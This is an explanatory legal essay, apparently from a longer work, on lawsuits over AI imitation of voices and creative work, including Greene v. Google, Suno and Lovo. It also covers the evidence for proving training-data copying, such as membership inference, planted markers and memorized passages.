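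The public evidence that listeners recognize Greene is mixed. The complaint quotes a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who thought the voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. It also quotes a travel-industry website, but that passage only compares the conversation to "your typical NPR explainer", which could describe dozens of presenters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that some people online had named Greene and others had suggested the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. Greene's friends are good judges of a resemblance but may not be typical of the public. A forensic company also gave Greene a voice-comparison score, which the complaint cites as evidence of training.

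Greene also argued that his voice could not have appeared in the output unless it had been in the training data, but training on recordings of an actor who naturally sounds like him would produce the same result.

### Preemption and the distinction between inputs and outputs

Google moved the case to federal court in March (Google, 2026). It argued preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. Without this rule, an author who lost a copyright case could sue again over the same copying by calling it unfair competition.

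In the Ninth Circuit, the Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the claim's subject matter falls within the Act's and the rights it asserts are equivalent to a copyright owner's. Greene (2026), in *David L. Greene Motion to Remand v. Google*, contested both conditions. On the second, he argued that a publicity claim requires appropriating someone's identity, which copyright infringement does not.

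On July 23, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California returned the case to state court. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he decided only the first part of the test. Showing that copyright does not protect a voice was not enough for Greene, because the Act's subject matter also includes material that copyright leaves unprotected, such as an idea in a book. Breyer therefore asked what each claim was about. Google said the case was essentially about copying Greene's recordings to build a competing product. Breyer replied that Google was focusing on the program's inputs, while Greene's claims were "fundamentally about the program's outputs", meaning a voice that sounded like Greene's.

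Two older cases had the opposite result. Copyright law displaced the publicity claims in both because the defendants had exploited the fixed performance itself. In Laws v. Sony Music (2006), a singer objected to a sample of her recording in someone else's song. In Fleet v. CBS (1996), actors objected to the distribution of a film containing their performances. Greene, by contrast, was complaining about new speech. Breyer reasoned that a voice is not fixed, so no recording can contain the whole of it.

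Google also argued that Midler was different because a human had imitated the voice. Breyer disagreed, writing that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

The distinction between inputs and outputs is more useful to a speaker who complains about a sound-alike than to one who objects only to training. In a footnote, Breyer wrote that Greene's unfair competition claim would be preempted to the extent that it treated copying as the wrongful act. If a company trained a model on a host's old episodes but the model never produced anything like the host's voice, the host could probably sue only for copyright infringement under Breyer's reasoning. Other cases may test this, including suits that book narrators and others have brought against Google and Meta over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI. Both companies were asking federal judges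 to dismiss those suits in August, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Breyer's ruling was about which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts on that question in favor of returning a case to state court, so a judge deciding preemption without that presumption might see some points differently. Breyer did not rule on Google's argument that Greene had failed to state a claim.

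Google then filed a demurrer in California state court, arguing that the complaint failed even if everything alleged in it was true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported in late October that a judge had overruled the demurrer. The lawsuit can therefore go ahead, but a judge ruling on a demurrer does not weigh the evidence, so Greene still has to prove that Google imitated him.

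### Is manner alone enough?

Greene's complaint covers his cadence and mannerisms as well as the sound of his voice. A claimant would have a harder case if a script imitated a host's manner but was read in an obviously different voice and didn't use the host's name.

New York's statute gives little protection to a speaker whose manner is imitated. In Burck v. Mars (2008), Robert Burck, a street performer known as the Naked Cowboy, sued over a video billboard in Times Square. He played the guitar there in white underpants, cowboy boots and a cowboy hat, and the billboard showed a blue M&M dressed the same way. Judge Denny Chin dismissed the publicity claim because the statute covered a living person's name, portrait, picture and voice, but not a character the person had created, even if viewers recognized the reference.

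Courts elsewhere have viewed identity more broadly. In Henley v. Dillard Department Stores (1999), a Texas store had advertised a henley, a style of collarless shirt, with the words "This is Don's henley". The people who created the advertisement admitted that the pun on the singer Don Henley's name was deliberate, and a federal judge ruled for him without a trial. The case shows that a pun can identify someone, but it is weak support for a right in manner because the pun was on a name.

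Keller v. Electronic Arts (2013) comes closer to protecting a person's manner. Sam Keller, a former college quarterback, sued over a video game in which an unnamed player had his jersey number, height, weight, home state and style of play. The company had sent questionnaires to team equipment managers to help it match players' distinctive behavior on the field. The Ninth Circuit rejected the company's free-speech defense at that stage and allowed Keller's claim to proceed. But style of play was only one of many matching details, and the number and team would have identified Keller without it.

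The same court had gone further in White v. Samsung (1992). An advertisement showed a robot in a wig and evening gown beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*. The judges held that the advertisement could evoke the identity of the show's hostess, Vanna White, even though the robot was not her likeness under the statute. Here too the identification depended largely on the setting, because the robot would not have evoked White without the game board.

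The closest match to an AI script in a comedian's manner is an older New York dispute over a Broadway musical, *A Day in Hollywood/A Night in the Ukraine*, in which actors imitated the Marx Brothers in a new story with new dialogue. In 1981 a federal trial judge held that the producers had violated the brothers' right of publicity. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year because, under California law at the time, the right had not passed to the brothers' heirs. California has since given heirs a statutory right, but the appeals court never decided whether imitating the act would have been unlawful if the brothers had been alive. The actors also copied the brothers' appearance, so the case was not only about words and timing.

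These cases suggest that manner can help identify a speaker but will seldom be enough on its own. The dentist routine, released in a stock synthetic voice under an invented name, would probably not support a claim in New York. In California the host could argue that listeners recognize the host from the routine, but other comedians also use clipped sentences and one-word answers. The argument would be much stronger if the imitator also copied the podcast's theme tune and the host's opening greeting.

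### Names, prompts and cloned actors

Using someone's name makes identification much easier. In Angwin v. Superhuman, the journalist Julia Angwin objects to Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, attaching writers' names to AI-generated writing advice. Such a claim does not require the advice to resemble anything the writer would say, and bad advice might make the injury worse. An expert on writing style could tell a court whether the advice sounds like Angwin, but that would not resolve a complaint about using her name to sell a service.

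In Isbell v. Suno, musicians are suing the maker of an AI music generator in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes the suit as a proposed class action. The musicians allege that a user who enters a musician's name receives music, text and artwork reminiscent of that musician, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The claims rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states.

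Suno answers that users write the prompts, that its software replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, and that nobody owns a style. The replacement would matter a great deal if it works as described, because "mournful country ballad with slide guitar" could describe hundreds of singers. The claimants could test it by generating one group of songs from the artist's name and another from a genre description, then asking listeners who have not seen the prompts which singer they hear. If listeners named the artist far more often in the first group, Suno's software would be preserving more than the genre.

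The claimants filed an amended complaint on November 24, 2026, adding 16 more acts. It also covers a newer Suno model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music but the claimants say still imitates named artists. Licensed training data would be a strong defense to a copyright claim about training, but a weaker one to a publicity claim, which concerns the person whom listeners recognize. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on November 25 "in light of the amended complaint". As The Tokyo Ticker noted, this was a procedural step, and Suno can challenge the new complaint.

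The plaintiffs in Lehrman v. Lovo, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, are voice actors who were not famous. They sold recordings through a freelance website to buyers who, they allege, worked for the AI company Lovo and said the recordings were for limited purposes such as academic research. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of both voices under invented names. Lehrman says he found out when he heard a podcast interview with a chatbot that seemed to be speaking in his voice.

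In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed part of the case, including the claim that the clones' new speech infringed the actors' recordings, under section 114(b). He let the New York publicity claims proceed, accepting that the statute can cover a digital clone, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. New York's statute does not require fame, so Lehrman and Sage did not need the widely known voice that Midler requires. These too were rulings on allegations, but the actors, unlike Greene, can document how the company got their recordings.

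### False endorsement

A speaker can also sue under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. Section 43(a) prohibits commercial uses of names, symbols and similar devices that are likely to confuse people about whether someone is affiliated with a product or approves of it. Courts have treated a celebrity's identity as a kind of trademark under this section. Waits won on this claim as well as on his voice claim, but the appeals court removed the $100,000 Lanham Act award because it duplicated damages he had already received.

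The Lanham Act can reach imitations that a state publicity statute does not. Robert Burck, who performs as the Naked Cowboy, sued over a candy dressed as him. Judge Chin dismissed his claim under New York's statute but allowed his false endorsement claim to continue, because people might think Burck had endorsed the candy. A jury would have had to decide whether they did. For a speaker with a distinctive persona, false endorsement may be the better claim in New York.

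In Lovo, Judge Oetken dismissed the Lanham Act claims of the voice actors, Lehrman and Sage, because their voices were the product Lovo was selling. Customers wanted a pleasant narrator and did not know or care who it was, so they had no reason to think that either actor endorsed the product. Greene's position would be somewhat stronger. Many users might like the NotebookLM host because it sounds like public radio, and only some would suppose that Greene had agreed to take part.

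A disclaimer such as "This is not David Greene" at the start of every episode would reduce the risk of confusion, if people heard it. But a publicity claim does not generally require confusion, so a producer who uses a recognizable voice to attract listeners can be liable even if every listener knows the voice is fake. The disclaimer might even help prove whom the producer had in mind.

### Laws on digital replicas

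Midler predates voice cloning, and lawmakers have begun writing statutes to address the technology. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. By covering simulations, the act avoids the gap that Midler exposed in California's statute. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. The maker of a general voice generator would argue that unauthorized imitation is not its product's primary purpose.

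California amended its law on deceased personalities, with effect from January 2025, to cover digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations that are readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The amendment took effect a year too late to apply to the Carlin special. Under a law like this, a claimant must prove that the defendants used a computer to make the voice, because a human impressionist does not produce a computer-generated representation. Without that proof, the claimant must rely on other publicity law.

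The federal NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in the Senate and House in April 2025, would create a national right in digital replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness. People could license the right, and it would survive their death. The bill would also give them a procedure for getting unauthorized replicas removed from online platforms. It covers realistic replicas of a voice or appearance, but not imitations of a person's manner of writing.

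Japan has reached a similar position without a statute. The anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to order TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. On September 30, 2026, the court ruled against Tsuda because the videos and the account were already gone, and it did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. But the judges compared a voice to a portrait as a symbol of individual personality, and stated as a general rule that using a voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights. The Tokyo Ticker describes the ruling as a first for Japan, where the Supreme Court had recognized publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012. The rule is promising for speakers, but a court applying it will still have to decide how recognizable a clone must be.

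Japan's economy ministry has also explained how existing unfair competition law might apply to cloned voices, using examples such as an alarm clock sold with an AI version of somebody's voice.

### Free speech and parody

A right to control one's identity can easily become a right to control what other people say. Satirists imitate politicians, biographers quote them and filmmakers hire actors to play them. In a dissent after White v. Samsung, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the court had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them. His objection is stronger for a podcast than for a Doritos commercial, because American courts give advertising less constitutional protection than other speech, while a comedy or political podcast is fully protected even if it earns money.

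California's courts apply a test from Comedy III v. Saderup (2001). An artist had sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. The state supreme court asked whether a celebrity's likeness was raw material for something new or "the very sum and substance" of the work, and found that the artist had added too little. Two years later the same court ruled for a publisher whose comic book depicted two real musicians as half-human worms.

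The Carlin special would have been a difficult case under this test. The defendants could say that an hour of new jokes about events after Carlin's death was a substantial creation of their own. The estate could cite Keller, where the game's makers had added a great deal but still showed the athletes doing what had made them famous, just as the special showed Carlin doing stand-up. The estate's argument seems stronger to the extent that people tuned in for the voice. The defendants would have had a better case if the special had used the voice to make fun of Carlin.

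Parody gets generous legal protection. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that a company could sell baseball cards mocking real players, partly because celebrities are unlikely to license ridicule of themselves. The same reasoning would protect a sketch that uses a cloned voice to mock a podcast host's rambling introductions, but it would not obviously protect a cloned host who simply presents the news. The ELVIS Act, the California amendment and the NO FAKES bill all contain exceptions that cover parody and satire. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that platforms facing legal risk will remove lawful parodies before anyone considers the exceptions. This is a reasonable worry about any takedown system, but it concerns enforcement, not whether speakers should have a right at all.

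It is also disputed whether a language model's output counts as speech. In a case about a teenager's suicide, Character.AI and Google argued that the Constitution protected what a chatbot had written. Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded at the dismissal stage, writing that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" were speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). Her reasoning does not fit most podcasts well, because a producer who reads a generated script and decides to publish it is speaking in much the same way as an editor who publishes someone else's article. It may matter more for a product like NotebookLM, which generates each conversation on request without anyone at Google reading it first.

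### Evidence that copyright does not require

A publicity claimant has to connect the disputed work to a person, rather than to an earlier work as in a copyright claim, so the most useful witnesses are often ordinary listeners.

Spontaneous recognition is better evidence than recognition after a hint, because a listener asked "Doesn't this sound like David Greene?" may say yes out of politeness. A survey can avoid this by playing the voice and asking who, if anyone, it brings to mind. It also needs a control, because people guess. Suppose 60 of 200 listeners name the host after hearing the disputed voice, and 20 of another 200 name the host after hearing a comparable presenter. The raw recognition rate is 30%, but 10% of listeners would have named the host anyway, leaving a difference of 20 percentage points.

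The same survey might produce a much weaker result for false endorsement. If 24 people in the first group and 10 in the second thought the host had approved the podcast, the difference would be only 7 percentage points. Listeners can recognize an imitation without believing that the person imitated agreed to it. A claimant with these results would do better to rely on the right of publicity.

Proving knowledge and intent requires evidence from inside the project. In Midler and Waits, that evidence included a refused offer, an instruction to a singer, and a producer's worries. For an AI imitation, it would include a prompt containing the speaker's name, a voice file labeled with that name, or messages complaining that an early version did not sound enough like the speaker. A copyright infringer, by contrast, can be liable without knowing that the work belonged to someone else, and intent mainly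 affects the remedy.

The claimant also has to prove commercial gain or loss. Advertising revenue, subscriptions and the use of the voice in promotional videos can show what the defendant gained, and a licensing market can show what the speaker lost. Greene's complaint cites Speechify, which paid for the right to create AI versions of Snoop Dogg's and Gwyneth Paltrow's voices. This example helps show that companies pay for voices, but not what a public radio host's voice would sell for.

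A speaker's consent can defeat a claim even when the imitation is perfect. A podcaster who signed a broad production contract may have agreed to more than they remember, but a voice actor may have sold a recording for one purpose without permitting another. In such cases, the contract may matter more than any expert analysis of the audio.

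## How does a claimant prove that material was copied?

Contracts can decide a copyright case too, because a claimant must own the material to sue over copying. In a lawsuit against Suno, the AI music company, Judge Saylor (2026) wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that the claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright, copying in fact, and substantial similarity. The first two depend mostly on paperwork and events, while substantial similarity depends on which parts of the work copyright protects.

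### Ownership

The owner of an American work must register it before suing. If the owner registers within five years of publication, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and the certificate is accurate. Saylor accepted the claimants' registrations as enough at the opening stage, but a defendant can rebut the presumption later.

A podcast host may not own the words they speak on the show, even if it carries their name. If a network employs the host and the host writes monologues as part of the job, the law treats the network as the author of those monologues. A freelance writer usually owns a script until they sign the rights away, so a host who paid for the script may have only permission to perform it.

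Co-hosts who write together usually own the result jointly. Either can sue without the other, but either can also give an outsider non-exclusive permission to use the material. An AI company with a license from one co-host would therefore have a good defense against the other.

### Access and innocent explanations

The simplest proof of copying is direct evidence, such as an admission or a log. In Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors, Meta had taken books from "shadow libraries", online collections of copyrighted works that are free to download, and used them to train its Llama models. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), both sides then asked for judgment on fair use. The plaintiffs did not need to infer copying from Llama's answers, but they lost on fair use.

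Without direct evidence, a claimant has to show access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to use the work, and similarities that copying explains better than coincidence, a shared source, or both writers having the same idea independently. These similarities can include facts and mistakes that copyright does not protect, because at this stage they are only evidence of whether copying occurred.

A similarity is "striking" if it is so close that innocent explanations, such as coincidence, are implausible. Some courts accept striking similarity in place of proof of access, but others also require some evidence that access was possible. In Selle v. Gibb (1984), Ronald Selle accused the Bee Gees of copying one of his songs in "How Deep Is Your Love". An expert testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and the jury found for Selle. But Selle had performed his song only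 two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven publishers, and nothing connected the performances or the publishers to the Bee Gees. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed.

The Bee Gees also had a tape of the session at which they composed the song. Independent creation is a complete defense, because resemblance without copying does not infringe copyright. Forgetting the source, however, is no defense. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". A scriptwriter who has listened to a host for years could also copy the host without realizing it.

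### Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin

Federal courts in California and the other western states used to follow the Ninth Circuit's "inverse ratio rule", which let a claimant who proved a high degree of access win with less similarity. Musicologize's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* gives the example of Williams v. Gaye, where nobody disputed access to Marvin Gaye's famous song, so the rule had already reduced the similarity required before the jury compared the songs.

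The court dropped the inverse ratio rule in 2020, in a case about whether the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" infringed "Taurus", a song by Randy Wolfe of the band Spirit. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2020), the jury had found that Wolfe's trust owned the copyright and that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus", but that the songs were not substantially similar. Three appeals judges ordered a new trial, but a larger panel reinstated the verdict. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020), the larger panel also unanimously rejected the rule, joining four other circuits.

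The judges wrote that the rule "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). A writer can, for example, own every George Carlin album and still write a routine that takes nothing from them. The judges also pointed out that streaming has made access trivial to prove for almost anything online, so the rule would have favored whoever was most popular.

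That reasoning applies even more strongly to a language model trained on much of the public web. Proof that a developer had every episode of a podcast helps to establish copying in fact, but it does not reduce the amount of protected expression the host must find in the disputed script.

According to Justia's *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the copyright in "Taurus" came under an older statute and covered only the single page of music deposited in 1967, so the jury could not use recordings with extra embellishments to judge similarity. Current law protects recordings, but a host should still check whether a registration covers the script, the audio or both.

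### Who had access?

With a human imitator, the same person had access to the host's episodes and wrote the script. When an AI system writes the script, access may have come from the developer training the model on the episodes, the user pasting in a transcript, or both.

The imitator who gave a model the label-maker monologue and got back the routine about an aunt with sticky notes clearly had access to the monologue, whether or not the developer had trained on the host's work. Another user might ask for a joke about a tidy father and receive the label-maker joke almost word for word. This user may never have heard of the host and may sincerely believe the joke is new, but it would not be an independent creation if the model had reproduced the host's words from its training data. Courts have not yet worked out how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

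The developer's records include lists of datasets, download logs, licenses and the datasets themselves. The user's records include uploaded files, prompts and saved conversations. Some users also fine-tune a model, meaning they train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A fine-tuning file made up of one host's transcripts would be excellent evidence, because it would show what material was used and suggest why.

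A claimant gets these records through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A host who sues only the rival podcaster can demand the podcaster's files directly but needs a subpoena for the AI company's. The host should ask early for records to be preserved, since users delete conversations and companies purge logs. Courts have been willing to order large disclosures. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

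Getting a dataset does not always reveal what is in it. In a suit by authors and artists against Google, the claimants complained that the material Google produced lacked the metadata they needed to identify copyrighted works. Google replied that it had "gone above and beyond" its duties, according to Mealey's *Google AI Copyright Case Proceeds As Court Preps For AI Metadata Discovery* (2025). In a joint statement filed that October, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the claimants said they had learned from testimony about more material Google had used in training. With 133 days left for discovery, the two sides were still arguing over whether Google had to produce certain datasets and confirm their use. A podcaster could face the same difficulty with a dataset of transcripts that lacked show names, and would then have to search the text for distinctive sentences.

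Download logs matter most when the work was never available as a file. Sony alleges that the AI music company Udio evaded YouTube's protections against "stream ripping", or saving a stream as a copy, and a judge allowed that claim to proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). Law360's *Google, OpenAI Can Toss State Law Claims In IP Row* reported that YouTube creators have also sued Google and OpenAI over the alleged use of their videos to train language models. Many podcasters post full episodes on YouTube and could make the same allegations.

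### Justice v. Suno

Claimants need some facts before they get discovery, but most of the useful facts are in the defendant's files. In August 2026 Judge Saylor had to decide how much a claimant must know at the start.

Country singer Tony Justice, the lead claimant, and two related companies allege that Suno copied their songs from YouTube to train its model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. Suno did not ask Judge Saylor to dismiss that claim. It did challenge the claim that its model had generated unauthorized versions of their songs, because the complaint did not identify any.

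Saylor held that there is "no categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at this stage. The claimants had described about 100 outputs that copied or closely resembled other people's songs. They had also alleged that Suno designed its model to mirror its training data, and cited a comment by Suno's chief executive that the model could replicate real artists' vocals and songs. Saylor thought it plausible to infer that the model had done the same with Justice's music, and left proof for later.

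Suno argued that the claimants could have looked for matches themselves because its product is open to the public. Saylor replied that whether the claimants can generate a copy now is a separate question from whether the model has ever generated one.

Earlier claimants had tried to avoid the problem by arguing that everything an AI model produces infringes the works it was trained on. In 2023 Judge William Orrick rejected that theory in Andersen v. Stability AI, a case about images. Ball, Lalla and colleagues note in *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* that the artists had conceded that no output was likely to closely match any particular training image. The artists amended their complaint with research papers on copying by image models, remarks by Stability's chief executive, and pictures generated from their names. Orrick then let the claim proceed, and Saylor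 relied on that second ruling.

In *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) objects to Saylor's inference because "Johnny B. Goode" appears in a model's training data in countless covers, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons, while an obscure country song may hardly appear at all. Evidence that the model can reproduce the famous song is therefore weak evidence about the obscure one. This is a good objection to the claim on the merits, and research on books supports it. It is a less persuasive reason to deny discovery, because discovery is how Justice would find out how often his songs appeared in the training data.

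A copyright claim can fail if the complaint does not connect the claimant's work to the model. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims in the Google case about ten models, including Veo and Gemma, with prejudice, so the claimants cannot bring them again. They had mentioned those models only once, in a long list, and had not alleged that any of their works were in the training data. "Plaintiffs do not allege any facts regarding these models at all", Lee wrote, as quoted in Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*. Claims about six other models, including Gemini and Imagen, survived, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

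The rulings are compatible because Justice alleged that Suno had copied his own songs, and he lacked only a matching output, whereas the artists had not connected their works to those ten models at all. A podcaster suing several AI companies should therefore explain, for each model, why the training data is likely to include the episodes.

Courts in other areas of law may not share Saylor's willingness to reason from what a model can do. According to Inside Class Actions, a California judge held in Thele v. Google, a July 2026 privacy decision, that allegations about what Google's AI could do with users' data did not show a concrete injury without facts about what it had done.

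### Testing a model for its training data

If the developer's records are missing or incomplete, a claimant can test the model. The usual method is membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, and training on a text tends to raise those probabilities. Unusually high probabilities suggest that the model was trained on the text, but they may also mean that the text is predictable. For example, a model would probably assign high probabilities to "Thanks for listening, and see you next week" even if it had never been trained on the episode.

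In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence a single exposure to a document in training provides. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and used a coin flip to choose which document in each pair went into the training data. They then repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with these substitutions. For comparison, they used the released version of OLMo, which was trained on the same data apart from the substitutions.

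In the 4,832 pairs where the model was trained once on a new document, that document gained more probability than its partner 85% of the time. Training therefore had a measurable effect, but it was too small to identify individual documents reliably. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the main test identified only 3.8% of the used ones. Tests without a comparison model identified at most 1.6%.

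The main test flags 3.8% of documents that the developer used and 1% of those it didn't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3.8. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the developer had used the document, a flag would raise it to 79%. If the developer had used only one document in 500, a flag would raise the chance to only 0.8%.

Setting a separate cutoff for short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site improved detection to 52%, but the same approach caught only 5.5% of scientific papers. A podcast transcript is long and varied, so it probably behaves more like a paper. Repetition also makes text easier to detect. The test caught about four in five papers that the model was trained on eight times, although that estimate rests on roughly 100 pairs. An episode copied onto a dozen transcript sites would be much easier to detect than one that appeared only on the host's own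 page.

A host with a large archive can test the whole collection instead. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even a podcaster with 200 episodes would need to match each published episode with a comparable one that the developer could not have used, and would also need a very similar model trained without the episodes. When the comparison model was a released version of OLMo trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs. With an earlier version from before this stage of training, it needed 87.

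Training on similar material is another source of error. Banaei and colleagues kept some scientific papers out of training, but the model still assigned them higher probability after training on other papers. That increase was nearly twice the additional increase from training on a particular paper itself. Likewise, a model trained on hundreds of interview shows might assign higher probability to an interview show it had not trained on.

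*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no membership inference test can prove the use of ordinary text in a commercial model. To measure the test's false positive rate, the claimant would have to retrain the model without the disputed text, which is impossible in practice. Comparing old episodes with episodes recorded after the model's training does not solve this, because topics and vocabulary change. Even unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, since people may have quoted or discussed the published version elsewhere. Banaei and colleagues could measure their error rate only because they controlled the training. For a claimant who cannot do that, a positive result is a good reason to demand the dataset, but it is much weaker evidence than the dataset itself.

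Failing to find a trace of the material in a model is also weak evidence. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Passages left weaker traces when the body of training data was larger, and a model could forget a passage that did not recur. A developer might therefore have used an episode early in training without leaving a detectable trace.

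### Planted text

A speaker who plans ahead can get much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a randomly chosen marker to a text before publishing it. For example, a host could write 1,000 nonsense phrases of the same kind, pick one at random and put it in a transcript. An analyst would later rank all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model has not learned from the transcript, the chosen phrase is no more likely than any other to rank first, so counting first place as a match gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the test counts a place in the top *k* of *N* candidates as a match, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This holds for any model, because no more than *k* candidates can be in the top *k* and the host chose without knowing which they would be.

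The host needs to keep dated proof of the full list and the random choice. A match would show that some copy of the transcript had reached the training data, though that copy might have come from a fan site.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to spread the marker through the whole text. Software rewrites each document several times, with a different hidden pattern of word choices in each version. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private and later checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by training a small model on four marked collections, each less than 0.001% of the training data. Had the model not seen the collections, results this extreme would have occurred between about 7 times in a million and 7 times in 10,000. The test produced no false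 positives in models that had not seen the marked text. The method suits show notes better than transcripts, because a rewritten transcript no longer records what the host said.

These tests need the model's probabilities, which a company may not reveal without a court order. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead planted passages about invented things, so that an owner can test a model by asking it about them. A podcaster could describe an imaginary cheese in the show notes and later ask the model where the cheese comes from. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) proposes a test for fine-tuning that looks for traces of a marked dataset in the model's output. Neither method helps with episodes that are already public and unmarked.

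### Memorized passages

A long, distinctive passage reproduced by a model is evidence that anyone can read. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose files are publicly available. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted anything above 0.1% as memorization. Reaching that threshold requires a high average probability per token, since a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

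Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay within passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant against Meta, the figure was 0.38%, although both books were in the model's training data. McBrearty predicted this pattern for songs. A well-known podcaster might be able to extract long passages from a model, while a little-known one probably would not, even if the developer had trained it on every episode of both shows. Extraction is not limited to open models like Llama, since *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial systems.

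Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives by testing models on text they could not have learned from the book itself. With novels published after the Llama models' training, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested a Ta-Nehisi Coates book on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which are all over the web.

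Fans quote a comedian's best-known lines all over the web. A model that can recite one of Carlin's routines has almost certainly learned his words, but perhaps from those quotations. The source matters if the estate alleges that the developer copied a particular album, but much less if it alleges that the model reproduces the routine.

Matching text needs to be long to be convincing evidence of copying, and some researchers have counted matches that are too short. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper wrote the critique because current and prospective claimants wanted to cite the study in court. The study counted every run of five or more matching words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require at least 50 tokens,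 or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages being tested, so a model could produce short matches by rearranging words from the prompt.

The study did not run the same procedure on books that the models had never seen, so nobody knows how many of its matches were false. Cooper, who points this out, has developed rival measures and is not neutral, but the omission is still serious. The study also found single matching passages of up to about 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary could explain. A claimant would do better to cite those passages than the percentages.

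### Which similarities are the best evidence?

All these tests concern what a model learned. A host must also connect the disputed script to their own work, and some similarities are much better evidence of that connection than others.

Shared errors are usually the strongest evidence of copying. Two writers can independently get the same fact right, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake. In Feist v. Rural (1991), Rural, a telephone company, had planted four fictitious entries in its directory, and all four appeared in a rival's. The entries proved copying, but Rural still lost in the Supreme Court because copyright did not protect its listings.

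An error can also show which source an imitator used. Suppose transcription software transcribes the end of the label-maker monologue as "he can find the human" instead of "he can find the cumin". If an imitation also has a second husband who "can find the human", its maker almost certainly worked from the transcript and not the audio. Before relying on this error, the host should check that it does not appear in a source both sides might have used.

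The next kind of evidence is a long verbatim run. The roommate routine contains 35 words in a row from the monologue, just under the minimum that researchers usually use to identify memorization. Courts are not bound by that minimum, and coincidence is hard to believe because the 35 words tell a specific joke. A run of the same length from a sponsor's advertisement would prove little, because the sponsor may have sent the same text to many shows.

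A rare phrase is weaker evidence because it is short, though several together can be stronger. The host should search for each phrase elsewhere, since one that sounds peculiar to a speaker may be common in that speaker's profession or home town. "LABEL MAKER" on a label maker is much less ordinary than a phrase like "the next man."

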